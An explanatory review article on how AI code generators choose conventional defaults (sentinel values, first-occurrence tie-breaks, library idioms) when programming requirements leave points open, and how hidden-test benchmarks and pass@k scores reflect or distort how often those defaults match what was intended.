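# How AI code generators fill in underspecified programming requirements with conventional defaults, and why that distorts evaluation

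## What does a programming requirement leave open, and how is generated code graded?

A programming requirement describes what a program should do, usually in ordinary language. AI code generators are large language models, or tools built on them such as GitHub Copilot, that write a program from a requirement. Researchers compare code generators on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of requirements with a procedure for deciding whether each generated program is correct. The procedure is usually to run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

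A requirement can have gaps, but a running program does something definite on every input, even if it crashes. This includes inputs the requirement's author never considered. Writing the program therefore settles the missing details. A human programmer who notices a gap can ask about it, but a code generator typically writes a complete program without asking.

Pawagi and Kumar (2024) give a small example in *Probeable Problems for Beginner-Level Programming-with-AI Contests*. The task is to write a function that takes a list of integers and returns the index of the smallest positive integer. Python counts indices from zero, so for [4, -2, 7] the answer is 0. The requirement has two open points, or details it does not settle: what to return if the list contains no positive integer, and which index to return if the smallest positive integer occurs more than once, as in [3, 1, 1], where 1 is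 at indices 1 and 2.

Many programmers would return -1 when no result exists and the first of the two positions when there is a tie. The -1 is a sentinel value, a special return value that signals the lack of a result. Pawagi and Kumar use this conventional version as their fully specified example. For a student programming contest, they wanted behavior that an AI tool would not guess, so they required the function to return -(len(x) + 1) when no result exists, where len(x) is the length of the list, and the largest index when there is a tie. The two versions compare as follows.

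| Input | Conventional version | Contest version |
|---|---|---|
| [] | -1 | -1 |
| [0] | -1 | -2 |
| [3, 1, 1] | 1 | 2 |

The first row can be misleading, because an empty list has length 0 and the contest formula therefore also gives -1. Anyone who checks only the empty list will conclude that the two versions treat a missing value alike. An input such as [0] shows the difference. An input on which two versions give different results is called a separating input, and it separates them only on the open point it touches. For example, [3, 1, 1] shows that the versions break ties differently, but it doesn't test how they treat a missing value.

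Denny, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Unknown*, deliberately gave students in a university course a problem with the same kind of ambiguity. The students had to search an array for the smallest even value, and the only example showed that the output for 50, 25, 2, 30, 45 is 2. Because 2 is both the smallest even value and its position, counting from zero, the example fits both a function that returns the value and one that returns the position. The course wanted positions, in descending order if there were several.

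### Readings, targets and defaults

A reading is one way of settling all the open points, and it corresponds to one behaviour of the program, however the code is written. The options at each open point multiply, so the number of readings grows quickly. Suppose that when the function in the running example finds no positive integer, it may return -1, return None (Python's value for "nothing"), return -(len(x) + 1) or stop with an error, and that in a tie it may pick either the first or the last index. The eleven-word requirement then has 4 × 2 = 8 readings.

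Richter and Papadakis (2026) formalize this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. A task description *d* has a set of feasible interpretations, I(*d*) = {P₁, P₂, …}, and the description is underspecified when the set contains programs that behave differently. The target, P\*, is the member of the set that the user or the benchmark's author has in mind. If whoever wrote the running example had wanted the largest negative integer, P\* would lie outside I(*d*), and the description would be wrong, which is a different defect from being underspecified.

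Richter and Papadakis count two programs as the same reading of a requirement if their outputs agree on every input in a test set T, so the result depends on T. For example, if T contains only the empty list, the conventional and contest versions above count as one reading, but adding [0] separates them.

The default is the reading that a code generator adopts without asking anyone when the requirement leaves a point open. Pawagi and Kumar gave GitHub Copilot the conventional version with both details spelled out, and it produced a correct program. When they deleted the two sentences with the details, Copilot still wrote a complete program, which returned None for a list without positive integers and the first index in a tie. This default is right about the tie but wrong about the missing value when graded against the conventional target, and the same code is wrong about both when graded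 against the contest target.

An underspecified requirement may not always have a target. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper on natural and formal languages, distinguish two kinds of underspecification. In pragmatic underspecification, the speaker has a preference and expects the listener to infer it. The speaker may know exactly what they want, discover that they care only on seeing a result, or delegate the choice but still reject a bad one. In indifferent underspecification, the speaker would accept any of the outcomes. Wagner and colleagues model a task as a set of explicit constraints stated in the text and a set of implicit ones that the user holds but doesn't state. An output is acceptable if it satisfies both sets. If the user has no implicit constraint on the missing value, then -1, None and -2 are all acceptable for [0], and no default can be wrong. With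 the same prompt, word for word, any of those defaults may be a failure if the user does have such a constraint.

Descriptions can also go wrong in more than one way. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, take three definitions from requirements engineering, the field concerned with writing down what software must do. A description is incomplete if it does not define the response to every class of input in every situation, ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation (because of vague wording, for instance), and contradictory if some of its statements conflict. They illustrate all three with a task that asks for the volume of a triangular prism:

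- Leaving out the word "triangular" made the task incomplete, and the model wrote a function that expected the area of the base as an input.
- Describing the prism as a three-sided form stretched across a distance made the task ambiguous, and the model computed only the area of a triangle.
- Mixing a request for code with a request for a textual formula made the task contradictory, and the model returned both.

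The running example is incomplete in this sense on both of its open points. Contradictory descriptions fit the formal definition less well, because strictly no program satisfies two conflicting statements, so I(*d*) would be empty. Richter and Papadakis include them because the programmer still has to choose which statement to follow, and each choice produces a different program.

### Which details go missing

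Pawagi and Kumar sort the details they removed from their contest problems into four kinds. The first is the definition of a term. "Palindrome" normally means a string that equals its own reverse, but the definition they removed ignored spaces and capitalization, so "race car" and "Racecar" also qualified.

The second kind of gap is behaviour on certain inputs, which includes the missing value in the running example. The gap may be a single input, such as the empty list, or a whole class of inputs, which is harder to fill because the answer for one input does not reveal the rule for the rest. Pawagi and Kumar single out a sub-type in which the text covers one category of input but omits a neighbouring one. One of their problems asks for a list in which numbers smaller than a given number come before larger ones, without specifying where numbers equal to it should go.

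Return types are the third kind. A function that reports the best days to buy and sell a stock could return the pair as a list or a tuple, which Python treats as unequal even when they hold the same numbers. The fourth kind is the tie-break, the rule that picks one element when several qualify. A missing tie-break is easy to overlook because the requirement often uses the word "the", as in "the integer that appears least often", which implies that there is exactly one.

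Pawagi and Kumar call this classification ad hoc, and some cases don't clearly fit it. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, use the request "Remove duplicates from a list", which a program can satisfy by keeping the order of first occurrence or by sorting the distinct values. The order of the output doesn't clearly belong to any of the four kinds. Liang and colleagues wrote twenty such pairs of rules. In one, the median of an even-length list is either the lower or the upper of the two middle values, which could count as a missing definition or a missing tie-break. Other pairs cover choices that programmers make just as routinely, such as whether an interval includes its upper bound, whether overlapping occurrences of a substring all count, and whether a final chunk shorter than the requested size stays in the result.

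Leaving such details out can be deliberate. Pawagi and Kumar trace the idea to G. Michael Schneider, who argued in 1978 that some assignments in introductory courses should be incomplete so that students learn to weigh the alternatives and make a reasonable decision. Several different programs can meet that standard, but automatic grading applies a narrower one.

### Hidden tests and pass@k

Early evaluations often compared the text of a generated program with the text of a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, because many differently written programs do the same thing and text comparison cannot recognise them. They graded behaviour instead, counting a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and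 checks the output. Tests that the model does not see before it writes the program are called hidden tests.

The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes all the tests. Drawing exactly *k* programs per task gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number *n* (200 in their experiments), count the number *c* that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

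The fraction is the probability that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* all come from the *n* − *c* failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of at least one success, which for *k* = 1 is the share of programs that pass. The score is the average of this probability over all tasks. If 3 out of 10 programs pass on some task, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that treating the draws as independent gives a biased estimate, which in this example is 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or about 0.83.

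Much of the evidence on defaults comes from three benchmarks. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, contains 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function signature, a short description and an average of 7.7 tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks. For each task, crowdworkers wrote a solution, three tests and a description, usually one sentence long. Austin and colleagues originally included the three tests in the prompt. LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, with about 17 tests each. It records release dates so that evaluators can use problems newer than a model's training data.

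HumanEval and MBPP also have extended versions. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that HumanEval+ adds an average of 754 tests per problem, and that MBPP+ adds 104 per task and repairs ambiguous descriptions. It also reports that LiveCodeBench has grown from 511 problems in May 2024 to 1,055.

Current models have little room left to improve on all three benchmarks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that frontier models score 95% or above on HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to noise in the datasets. *BenchEvolver* (2026) reports an average pass@1 above 90% on LiveCodeBench. A model that scores 95% on MBPP+, which has 378 tasks, fails only 19 of them, so a few debatable tasks can make up a large share of its failures.

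Tests of this kind accept only one reading of a requirement, even when the requirement allows several, because of where their expected outputs come from. *BenchEvolver* describes a benchmark task as a statement, a reference solution, a hidden test suite and the machinery that runs them, and it gets the expected outputs for its own tasks by running the reference solution. That solution is a complete program, so it implements one choice for every point the requirement leaves open. Its author may have thought hard about the empty list or may have been, in Wagner and colleagues' terms, entirely indifferent to it, but the function still returns something for it, and if the tests include the empty list, that result becomes the only answer they accept. Jain and colleagues left problems with multiple correct answers out of LiveCodeBench because input-output examples are not suitable for grading them.

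Tests enforce one reading of a requirement only on the inputs they include. In the running example, the conventional program and the contest program would both pass a suite that included [] but neither [0] nor any list with a tie. Adding tests, as HumanEval+ and MBPP+ do, catches more bugs, but it can also force programs to match the reference solution on more of the points that the requirement leaves open.

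Some benchmark specifications are incomplete or ambiguous, even though *Vibe Coding* concludes that benchmarks do not measure performance on incomplete specifications. That conclusion seems right about what the benchmarks' designers intended. Austin and colleagues noticed that some MBPP descriptions lacked detail or were somewhat ambiguous, such as a request to count the squares in a rectangle, and they produced a hand-checked subset of 426 tasks. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites a finding from SpecFix, a tool that repairs task descriptions automatically, that 43.58% of benchmark descriptions contained ambiguity that could be acted on. SpecFix compares the behaviour of programs sampled from a model, so its count depends partly on how much the samples happen to vary.

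Richter and Papadakis list twelve defective MBPP tasks by number. Task 294 asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and strings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal. The tests required the largest integer, so these programs failed.

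## Which defaults do code generators choose, and where do they come from?

Pawagi and Kumar print the program that GitHub Copilot wrote for the running example without the two missing details, so a reader can see which lines make it return None when nothing is found and the first index in a tie. After the function's header, the program works like this:

1. `smallest = None` and `smallest_index = None` set up two variables, one for the best number so far and one for its position.
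2. `for i, num in enumerate(nums)` goes through the list from left to right, and `i` counts the positions from 0.
3. `if num > 0` skips zeros and negative numbers.
4. `if smallest is None or num < smallest` checks whether the number is the first positive one or smaller than the best so far. If it is, the next two lines store the number and its position.
5. `return smallest_index` gives back whatever position the variable holds at the end.

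No line here handles a list without positive integers. For [0], step 3 skips the only element, nothing replaces the initial None, and step 5 returns it. The default for a missing value is therefore whatever value was set before the loop. When Copilot worked from the full description, it wrote almost the same loop but started the index at -1. The header declares that the function returns an integer, and None is not an integer, but the program still runs because Python doesn't enforce such declarations.

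The tie-break comes from the `<` in step 4. In [3, 1, 1], the second 1 is not smaller than the first, so the stored index stays at 1.

In *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks*, Nandan and Kumar (2025) gave Copilot a very similar task, min_index, which is to find the index of the smallest digit in a string. The prompt included one example, in which '2025' gives 1. Copilot's program again picked the first occurrence in a tie, but it returned -1 for a string without digits. Nandan and Kumar consider both choices reasonable. The program also treated every character as a digit, which they consider unreasonable. They describe another possible result for a string without digits, which is to return the string's length, so that 'abcde' gives 5.

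So there is no single default for a missing result, even for one tool and two nearly identical tasks. Pawagi and Kumar call -1 the conventional output and write that AI tools are very likely to suggest it, although the program in their figure returns None. It is hard to say why the two tasks came out differently. One takes a list and the other a string, only the min_index prompt contained an example, and the model behind Copilot may have changed in the meantime.

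*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives a third example, a seven-line function that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote when asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The function returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair it finds, and returns an empty list if no pair exists. The three programs therefore return different values when they find nothing (None, -1 and []), but all three settle ties by taking the first candidate they find.

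Wu also counted such choices on a larger scale, in code that language models wrote for 180 ambiguous tasks. Wu calls a choice an implicit assumption if the prompt doesn't state it, the code treats it as settled, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but produce a meaningfully different program. The code contained 676 of these assumptions, between two and five per task. Choices about what input to expect occurred in 86% of the tasks, choices about how to signal failure in 81%, and choices about the form of the output in 75%. Choices about performance occurred in 76%, but these often aren't open points in the sense used here, because a slow program and a fast one can return the same results. Wu picked the tasks for their ambiguity, so the percentages don't measure how common gaps are in ordinary requirements.

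### What a model lists as its assumptions

Reading code is one way to find defaults. Another is to ask the model. Jahan and Wang, in *How Does ChatGPT Make Assumptions When Creating Erroneous Programs?*, a 2025 conference paper, did this for all 164 HumanEval tasks. One prompt asked for up to three pieces of information that would help the model write a more precise solution, together with its current assumption about each. A second prompt asked for the program. Jahan and Wang ran the programs on HumanEval's tests, found that 17 failed, and compared each of the 17 with the assumptions on its list. They sorted the failures into four groups:

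| Cause of the failure | Programs |
|---|---|
| The model listed a wrong assumption | 4 |
| The code contains a wrong assumption that the model did not list | 3 |
| The model listed a correct assumption, but the code violates it | 5 |
| Other coding errors | 5 |

Jahan and Wang conclude that 53% of the failures relate directly to listed assumptions (the first and third rows) and 71% to assumptions of any kind (the first three rows). Both figures include the five programs for which the model guessed the requirement correctly but made a coding mistake. Only seven failures, or 41%, come from a wrong guess about the requirement. One of these is HumanEval task 145, which asks for a list of integers in ascending order of the sum of their digits. The model assumed that minus signs don't count, but in the tests they do. In task 134, which is about the last character of a string, it wrongly assumed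 that trailing spaces don't matter.

Even the count of seven includes a doubtful case. Task 130 defines a sequence in which some terms depend on the term after them, and the model's output described the rule as non-standard and the value at zero as unclear. That seems closer to confusion than to a conventional default.

The study's abstract names GPT-4o, but its method section names GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. More importantly, Jahan and Wang examined assumptions only where the program failed, so we don't know how many of the 147 passing programs relied on correct assumptions, or on wrong ones that the tests didn't check. The results are therefore some evidence about why programs fail, but very little about how often a default is wrong.

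Asking a model to list its assumptions may not reveal the defaults in its code, because the list is also generated text and the two can differ. In the third row of the table, the model listed the usual starting values for the Fibonacci numbers, 0 at position zero and 1 at position one, but the program it wrote treated position zero as an error.

### Common open points and their usual defaults

The next table compares the defaults from these programs and lists. The HumanEval tasks are from Jahan and Wang, and for those the table shows the default the model listed, even if the model's code did something else. "Usual" means that the choice appeared in these examples and matches common practice. None of the studies measured how often a model makes each choice.

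| Open point | Usual default | Where it appeared | Defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | -1, None or an empty list | Running example, min_index, pair search | Raise an error |
| Tie | The first candidate | Running example, min_index, pair search | The last one, or all of them |
| Empty input | An empty result | HumanEval task 145 | Raise an error |
| Negative number | Ignore the minus sign when adding digits | HumanEval task 145 | Count the first digit as negative |
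| Invalid input | Write code as if it never occurs | min_index | Skip it or raise an error |
| "Between a and b" | Include both ends | HumanEval task 163 | Leave out b |
| Index origin | Count from 0 | Running example | Count from 1, as MATLAB and R do |
| Changing the argument in place | Leave it alone and return a new list | HumanEval task 145 | Reorder the original list |
| Upper and lower case | Treat them as different | HumanEval tasks 86 and 154 | Ignore the difference |

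Several of the alternatives are conventions too. Python's `range(a, b)` excludes b, so a programmer thinking of `range` and one thinking of the English word "between" may disagree about the upper bound. Python also supports both ways of sorting a list, since `sorted` returns a new list and `list.sort` reorders the original.

### Library conventions

One candidate source is the behaviour of standard library functions, because programmers see it daily and copy it. In *index and find*, an answer to a beginner's question on a mailing list, Johnson (2005) quotes the official reference on Python's two methods for locating text in a string. `find` returns the lowest index at which the text occurs, or -1 if it doesn't occur. `index` does the same but raises a ValueError when the text is missing. The description of `find` still specified the lowest index and -1 ten years later, when Lemon complained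 about another part of it in *Documentation for str.find() is confusing*. The data analysis library pandas follows the same rule as `find` for whole columns of strings, and so does JavaScript's `indexOf` for strings and arrays.

This record closely fits min_index, which searches a string and returned -1 when it found no match and the first occurrence when it found several. It fits the running example less closely. Python lists have only the `index` method for finding an item's position, and it raises an error when the item is missing, whereas Copilot returned None.

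There is also a respectable argument for returning None. In *str.index() and str.find() versus only list.index()*, Steven agrees with another Python user that -1 was a poor choice, because it is a valid index in Python, where negative positions count from the end. A program that searches for a letter, gets -1 and uses it without checking will silently pick the last character of the string. Steven would have preferred None, which Python's `re.match` already returns when a pattern doesn't match. Using None as an index raises an error, so the mistake shows up at once.

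For ties, the library precedent is more uniform. Python's `min` and `max` both return the first of several equal items. They did so long before this was guaranteed, and *Document 'stability' of builtin min() and max()*, a 2010 entry in Python's issue tracker, proposed documenting it as a guarantee. A message titled *Behaviour of max() and min() with equal keys* argues that `min` should return the first of the equal items and `max` the last, so that the two results always match the first and last elements of the sorted list. The argument is sound, but Python kept "first" for both functions.

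Python's built-in functions follow no uniform rule for empty input. Real Python's *Python's min() and max()* shows that `min([])` raises a ValueError unless the caller supplies a default value, but mathspp's *The default values* notes that `sum([])` is 0, `all([])` is True and `any([])` is False. The mathspp article argues that `max` is "broken" because mathematics has a suitable answer for the empty list there too, namely minus infinity, which is never larger than any other number. A code generator that followed library practice exactly would need to identify which operation the requirement most resembles.

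The conventions are documented, but the evidence that they cause the defaults is much weaker. The only evidence is that the defaults resemble the conventions, and the resemblance is good for ties and the string task but poor for the list task. Resemblance also does not establish the direction of influence, since library designers and ordinary programmers may share the same habits.

### Loops and other idioms

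A default can also follow from the form of the code, without any thought about the open point. The scanning loop in Copilot's program is the clearest case. Here is what happens to the stored index for [3, 1, 1] with the strict comparison `<`, and with the non-strict `<=` in its place:

| Position | Number | Stored index with `<` | Stored index with `<=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
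| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With `<`, an equal number never replaces the one already stored, so the program keeps the first of the tied elements. With `<=`, each equal number replaces the one before, so it keeps the last. Both versions are correct for the requirement as written. Human programmers also make mistakes with this choice, as when one team in Pawagi and Kumar's contest fixed its solution to the stock-trading problem by changing a `<` to `<=`.

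The missing value depends on the idiom as well. Python programmers could replace the whole loop of the running example with one line:

```python
return nums.index(min(n for n in nums if n > 0))
```

The one-liner also returns the first index in a tie, but for [0] it raises a ValueError because `min` receives an empty iterable. The loop and the one-liner are equally natural implementations of the same requirement, but they behave differently in the case it leaves open.

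Even "first" can mean different things. GPT-4o's pair search used a hash map, a table that stores the numbers seen so far so that the program can quickly check whether the current number's partner is among them. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4] and the target 5, such a program stops at 3, because it has already seen 2, and returns positions [1, 2]. The slower textbook solution, a pair of nested loops, tries every partner for the first number before moving on, so it finds 1 and 4 and returns [0, 3]. Wu classifies the hash map as a performance default, but in this case it also affects which pair the program returns.

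The tendency to return the first match appears in the contest results, although these mix human work with AI output. One problem was to find the integer that appears least often, and the intended answer in a tie was the smallest such integer. For the list [0, 1], where the first tied integer is also the smallest, 93% of submissions were correct, but for [1, 0], where it is not, only 54% were. Pawagi and Kumar attribute the gap to contestants who defaulted to the first tied integer or used a tool that did. In a more extreme example from Jahan and Wang's study, HumanEval task 135 explicitly specifies the largest index with a certain property, but the generated code returned the smallest.

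Code generators can adopt default definitions in the same way. For their contest's practice problem, Pawagi and Kumar had the code generator Codeium write a palindrome check. It compared the string with its reverse, `s[::-1]`, which is the standard Python idiom. Using this idiom alone makes the definition of a palindrome case-sensitive, so "Racecar" fails.

The evidence for this source is direct, at least about the last step, because anyone can run the loop with `<` and then with `<=` and see the tie-break change. That test doesn't explain why the code generator wrote `<`, or why it started the index at None one time and at -1 another.

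### Frequency in training data

The usual explanation is that code generators choose defaults that are common in their training data. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes a lot of public code, so continuations that are common in similar contexts become more probable. If most scanning loops in that collection use `<`, most generated ones will too. This explanation also covers library conventions and idioms, since the training data is full of them.

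A direct test would count how often comparable functions in a training collection return -1, return None or raise an error, and compare those shares with a model's choices. None of the studies here made such a count. The available experiments instead change a convention, tell the model about the change, and measure how much worse it does.

The best-known of these is by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (a different Wu from the one behind *AssumptionMiner*). They invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that positions count from 1. They then asked models to solve HumanEval tasks in it. On the 53 tasks where the difference affects the tests, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 82.5% in Python to 40.5% in ThonPy, and GPT-3.5's fell from 68.9% to 25.1%.

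The algorithms are the same in both languages, so a model that had learned them in a general form should lose little accuracy. But counting from 1 may cause extra mistakes, especially for a model that has to translate a familiar solution step by step. Wu and colleagues also used very simple indexing questions to check whether the models had understood the rule. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 answered 78% correctly in ThonPy and 95% in Python, so some of the drop comes from trouble with the rule itself.

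The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues separates frequency from difficulty somewhat better. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers perfectly in base 10. In bases 8 and 16, which programmers use regularly, it got 82% and 63% right, but in bases 9 and 11 it got only 23% and 38%. Bases 9 and 11 should in principle be no harder than 8 and 16, and are closer to 10, but they are rarer. Wu and colleagues infer this rarity from general knowledge and say they can't be certain how rarely a condition occurs in training data.

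GPT-4 is now an old model. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test of the same idea. Eleven models received short programs in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for what each operator does, and had to give the final values of the variables. One condition swapped familiar meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". Another replaced the operators and keywords with symbols from an ancient Caucasian script but kept their ordinary meanings. The percentages of correct answers below are for programs adapted by hand from coding problems, with the rules written in one of two notations.

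| Model | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Swapping the plus sign hurt the performance of o3-mini and GPT-5-mini far more than using symbols that are rare in training data. This suggests that the learned meaning of `+` interferes, because if unfamiliarity were the only problem, the rare symbols should do at least as much damage. Thimmaiah and colleagues had checked beforehand that most of the models could match the formal rules to plain descriptions, so misreading the notation is an unlikely explanation.

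The swap barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on these programs. On much longer, automatically generated programs, with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% under standard rules, 49% with unknown symbols and 26% under swapped rules. So the old meanings still interfered on the longer programs.

These experiments are indirect evidence about defaults. In both studies the prompt stated the unusual rule, and Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models to predict what code does, not to write it. The experiments therefore measure how strongly a convention influences models when an explicit instruction contradicts it. It is reasonable to infer that if models sometimes follow a convention over a written rule, they will very likely follow it when the requirement doesn't specify a rule. This inference doesn't weaken as models improve, because even a model that follows every stated rule must return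 something for [0] when no rule covers it, and the most common choice in its training data is an obvious candidate.

Later stages of training could also matter. Developers often train models further by rewarding programs that pass tests, and if those tests accept only one answer for the empty list, the model would be rewarded for choosing that default. None of these experiments separates this effect from that of frequency.

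### The case for following convention

There is a good case for conventional defaults. Suppose a client asks for the index of the smallest positive integer and says nothing more. A function that returns the first index in a tie does what most readers would expect. A programmer who delivered the contest version, with its -(len(x) + 1), would have to explain the formula. Neither an AI tool nor a sensible colleague would guess it. If the standard is Schneider's "reasonable decision" on the missing details, the conventional program meets it and the contest's own solution arguably doesn't.

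Asking about every unstated requirement would also burden users. Wu's tasks contained 3.8 implicit assumptions on average, and few people want to answer four questions before they receive a seven-line function. Some of those questions would be about details on which the user has no preference. Conventions also let people who later read or call the code predict its behaviour without studying it.

Nandan and Kumar disagree. They think a good programmer asks clarifying questions before writing any code, and they built a tool for asking users about specific inputs. Their example also shows the limits of appealing to convention. Convention supports "first occurrence" in min_index, but it can't justify treating letters as digits, which no reader would expect. It also doesn't settle the choice between -1 and None, since experienced programmers defend both.

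A common default is not necessarily a competent one. Wu describes a typical generated login system that protects passwords with MD5, an outdated method, although bcrypt, a much stronger one, is available. The request only said to check credentials and return a session token, so the program satisfies it and would pass any test that logs a user in. A careful programmer given the same vague request would not have chosen MD5. Older practices are common in public code, so code generators tend to reproduce them whether or not they are good.

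Which consideration matters more depends on how often the conventional choice is the one the user wanted. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) states that empirical evidence is still lacking on whether models repair incomplete requirements by correctly inferring the missing details, or make matters worse by immediately turning every ambiguity into code.

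## How often does the default match what was wanted?

The match rate is the share of open points, or of tasks, on which the default matches the target. To measure it directly, a researcher needs a requirement with a known open point, a record of which reading was wanted, and a program written by a model that hasn't seen that record. Few studies have all three. Most studies delete details from a benchmark's task descriptions and report how far pass@1 falls, which only partly reflects the match rate because other effects also contribute to the fall.

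### Direct measurements

For code, *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. Mitsui had Claude Sonnet 5 turn MBPP problems into requirements that leave one point open, each with two reference programs that settle the point differently. One requirement is to compute the volume of a sphere from its radius. For a radius of -2, one reference program raises an error, while the other applies the formula and returns -33.51. Of 125 drafts, 40 remained after the checks, the review and a later round of repairs.

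Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 then wrote programs for these requirements without guidance on the open point, and Mitsui ran each program on a separating input to see which reading it followed. The target reading came from a set of general rules, such as that invalid input must raise an exception. They settled the open point in 36 of the 40 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5's default differed from the target on 10 tasks and GPT-5.5's on 11.

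Mitsui doesn't calculate a match rate from these counts, but they imply 26 out of 36 (72%) for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25 out of 36 (69%) for GPT-5.5. The denominator excludes the four tasks that no rule covers, because they have no target to match. A later experiment in the same paper confirms the count. It used only tasks on which the default already agreed with the rule, and there were 51 across the two models (26 + 25).

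A match rate of about 70% is not very high when there are only two readings, since random guessing would match half the time. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two models together range from 53% to 84%.

The figure also depends heavily on the rules. In one task, the rule required an error when two lists had different lengths, and the default didn't raise one. In another, the rule said to preserve a number's type, and the default did so, returning 29.75 for an input of 3.5. If a team had the opposite house rules, the same programs would have matched on only about 30% of the tasks, because nearly all the programs followed one of the two reference readings.

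The choice of tasks also affects the result. Claude declined to construct an open point for 47 of the 125 problems, and the review removed some others because programmers don't use one of the two alternatives. Programmers differ in practice on the points that remain. Only two of the 40 tasks concern ordering, so tie-breaks, where library conventions are most uniform, can have had little effect on the result. The match rate would probably be higher on points with such uniform conventions.

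The other direct measurement comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which covers the prompts developers write for applications built on language models rather than requests for code. One example is a travel adviser that ought to mention visas when a trip crosses a border. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining existing code. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and they checked how often GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini met the other ten.

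In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. A case is one model with one prompt and one unstated requirement. A model that mentioned visas in 95% of the relevant answers would count as missing the requirement, so a looser threshold would give a higher match rate.

The rate also varied a lot with the type of requirement. It was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. The missing value in the running example is most like a conditional requirement, because both concern a case that the typical input never reaches.

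Even for a single requirement, the default varied between prompts and model versions. Accuracy on an unstated requirement varied between prompts more than twice as much as accuracy on a stated one. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text if the prompt didn't ask for it.

The 41.1% also depends on which requirements were tested. Yang and colleagues took some from published prompts but derived others from possible failures and smaller models' mistakes, which favours requirements that models tend to miss. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts by default, so the developers who wrote those prompts may have specified many things the model would have done anyway.

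### An estimate from pass rates

The deletion studies don't record which reading each program follows, but a simple model gives an estimate. Let *s* be pass@1 with the full description, *u* pass@1 with the underspecified one, and *m* the match rate. Suppose that a program with the wrong reading always fails, and that a program with the right reading passes as often as it would have with the full description. Then

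$$u = m \times s, \quad\text{so}\quad m \approx \frac{u}{s}$$

Richter and Papadakis report results for three models on three benchmarks. For LiveCodeBench they used only the 182 problems published after the start of 2025, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. Each cell below shows pass@1 in percent with the full description, then with the underspecified one, and the ratio in brackets.

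| Model | MBPP+, incomplete | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7 → 39.1 (0.49) | 92.9 → 87.9 (0.95) | 30.8 → 28.5 (0.93) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.8 → 32.7 (0.43) | 84.1 → 71.4 (0.85) | 28.1 → 25.2 (0.90) |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.5 → 32.7 (0.43) | 68.0 → 61.2 (0.90) | 37.0 → 34.4 (0.93) |

GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 have identical pass rates on the incomplete MBPP+ tasks with 1, 5, 10 and 25 samples. This may be a copying error, so the Claude row is the safest to use.

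Taken at face value, the ratios mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5's default was right on about half of the incomplete MBPP+ tasks and on more than nine in ten of the others. But the formula relies on rough assumptions, and some make these estimates too high and others too low.

First, a program based on the wrong reading still passes if no hidden test input separates that reading from the intended one. When this happens to a share *q* of the wrong readings, the ratio equals *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*, which is higher than the match rate *m*. With *q* = 0.2, a ratio of 0.49 corresponds to a match rate of only 0.36, while a ratio of 0.95 corresponds to 0.94.

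The formula also assumes that the full descriptions completely specify the target behavior, but some don't, such as MBPP task 294 on the maximum of a mixed list. If the full descriptions lead to the target on only 90% of tasks, the ratio must be multiplied by 0.9, which lowers it from 0.49 to 0.44. Both corrections lower the estimate.

On the other hand, besides settling an open point, a deleted sentence may have hinted at the algorithm or repeated something the model would otherwise overlook. Part of the fall in pass@1 then comes from ordinary coding mistakes, and the ratio is too low. The ratio is also wrong if the tasks on which the model guesses well are systematically easier or harder to program than the rest.

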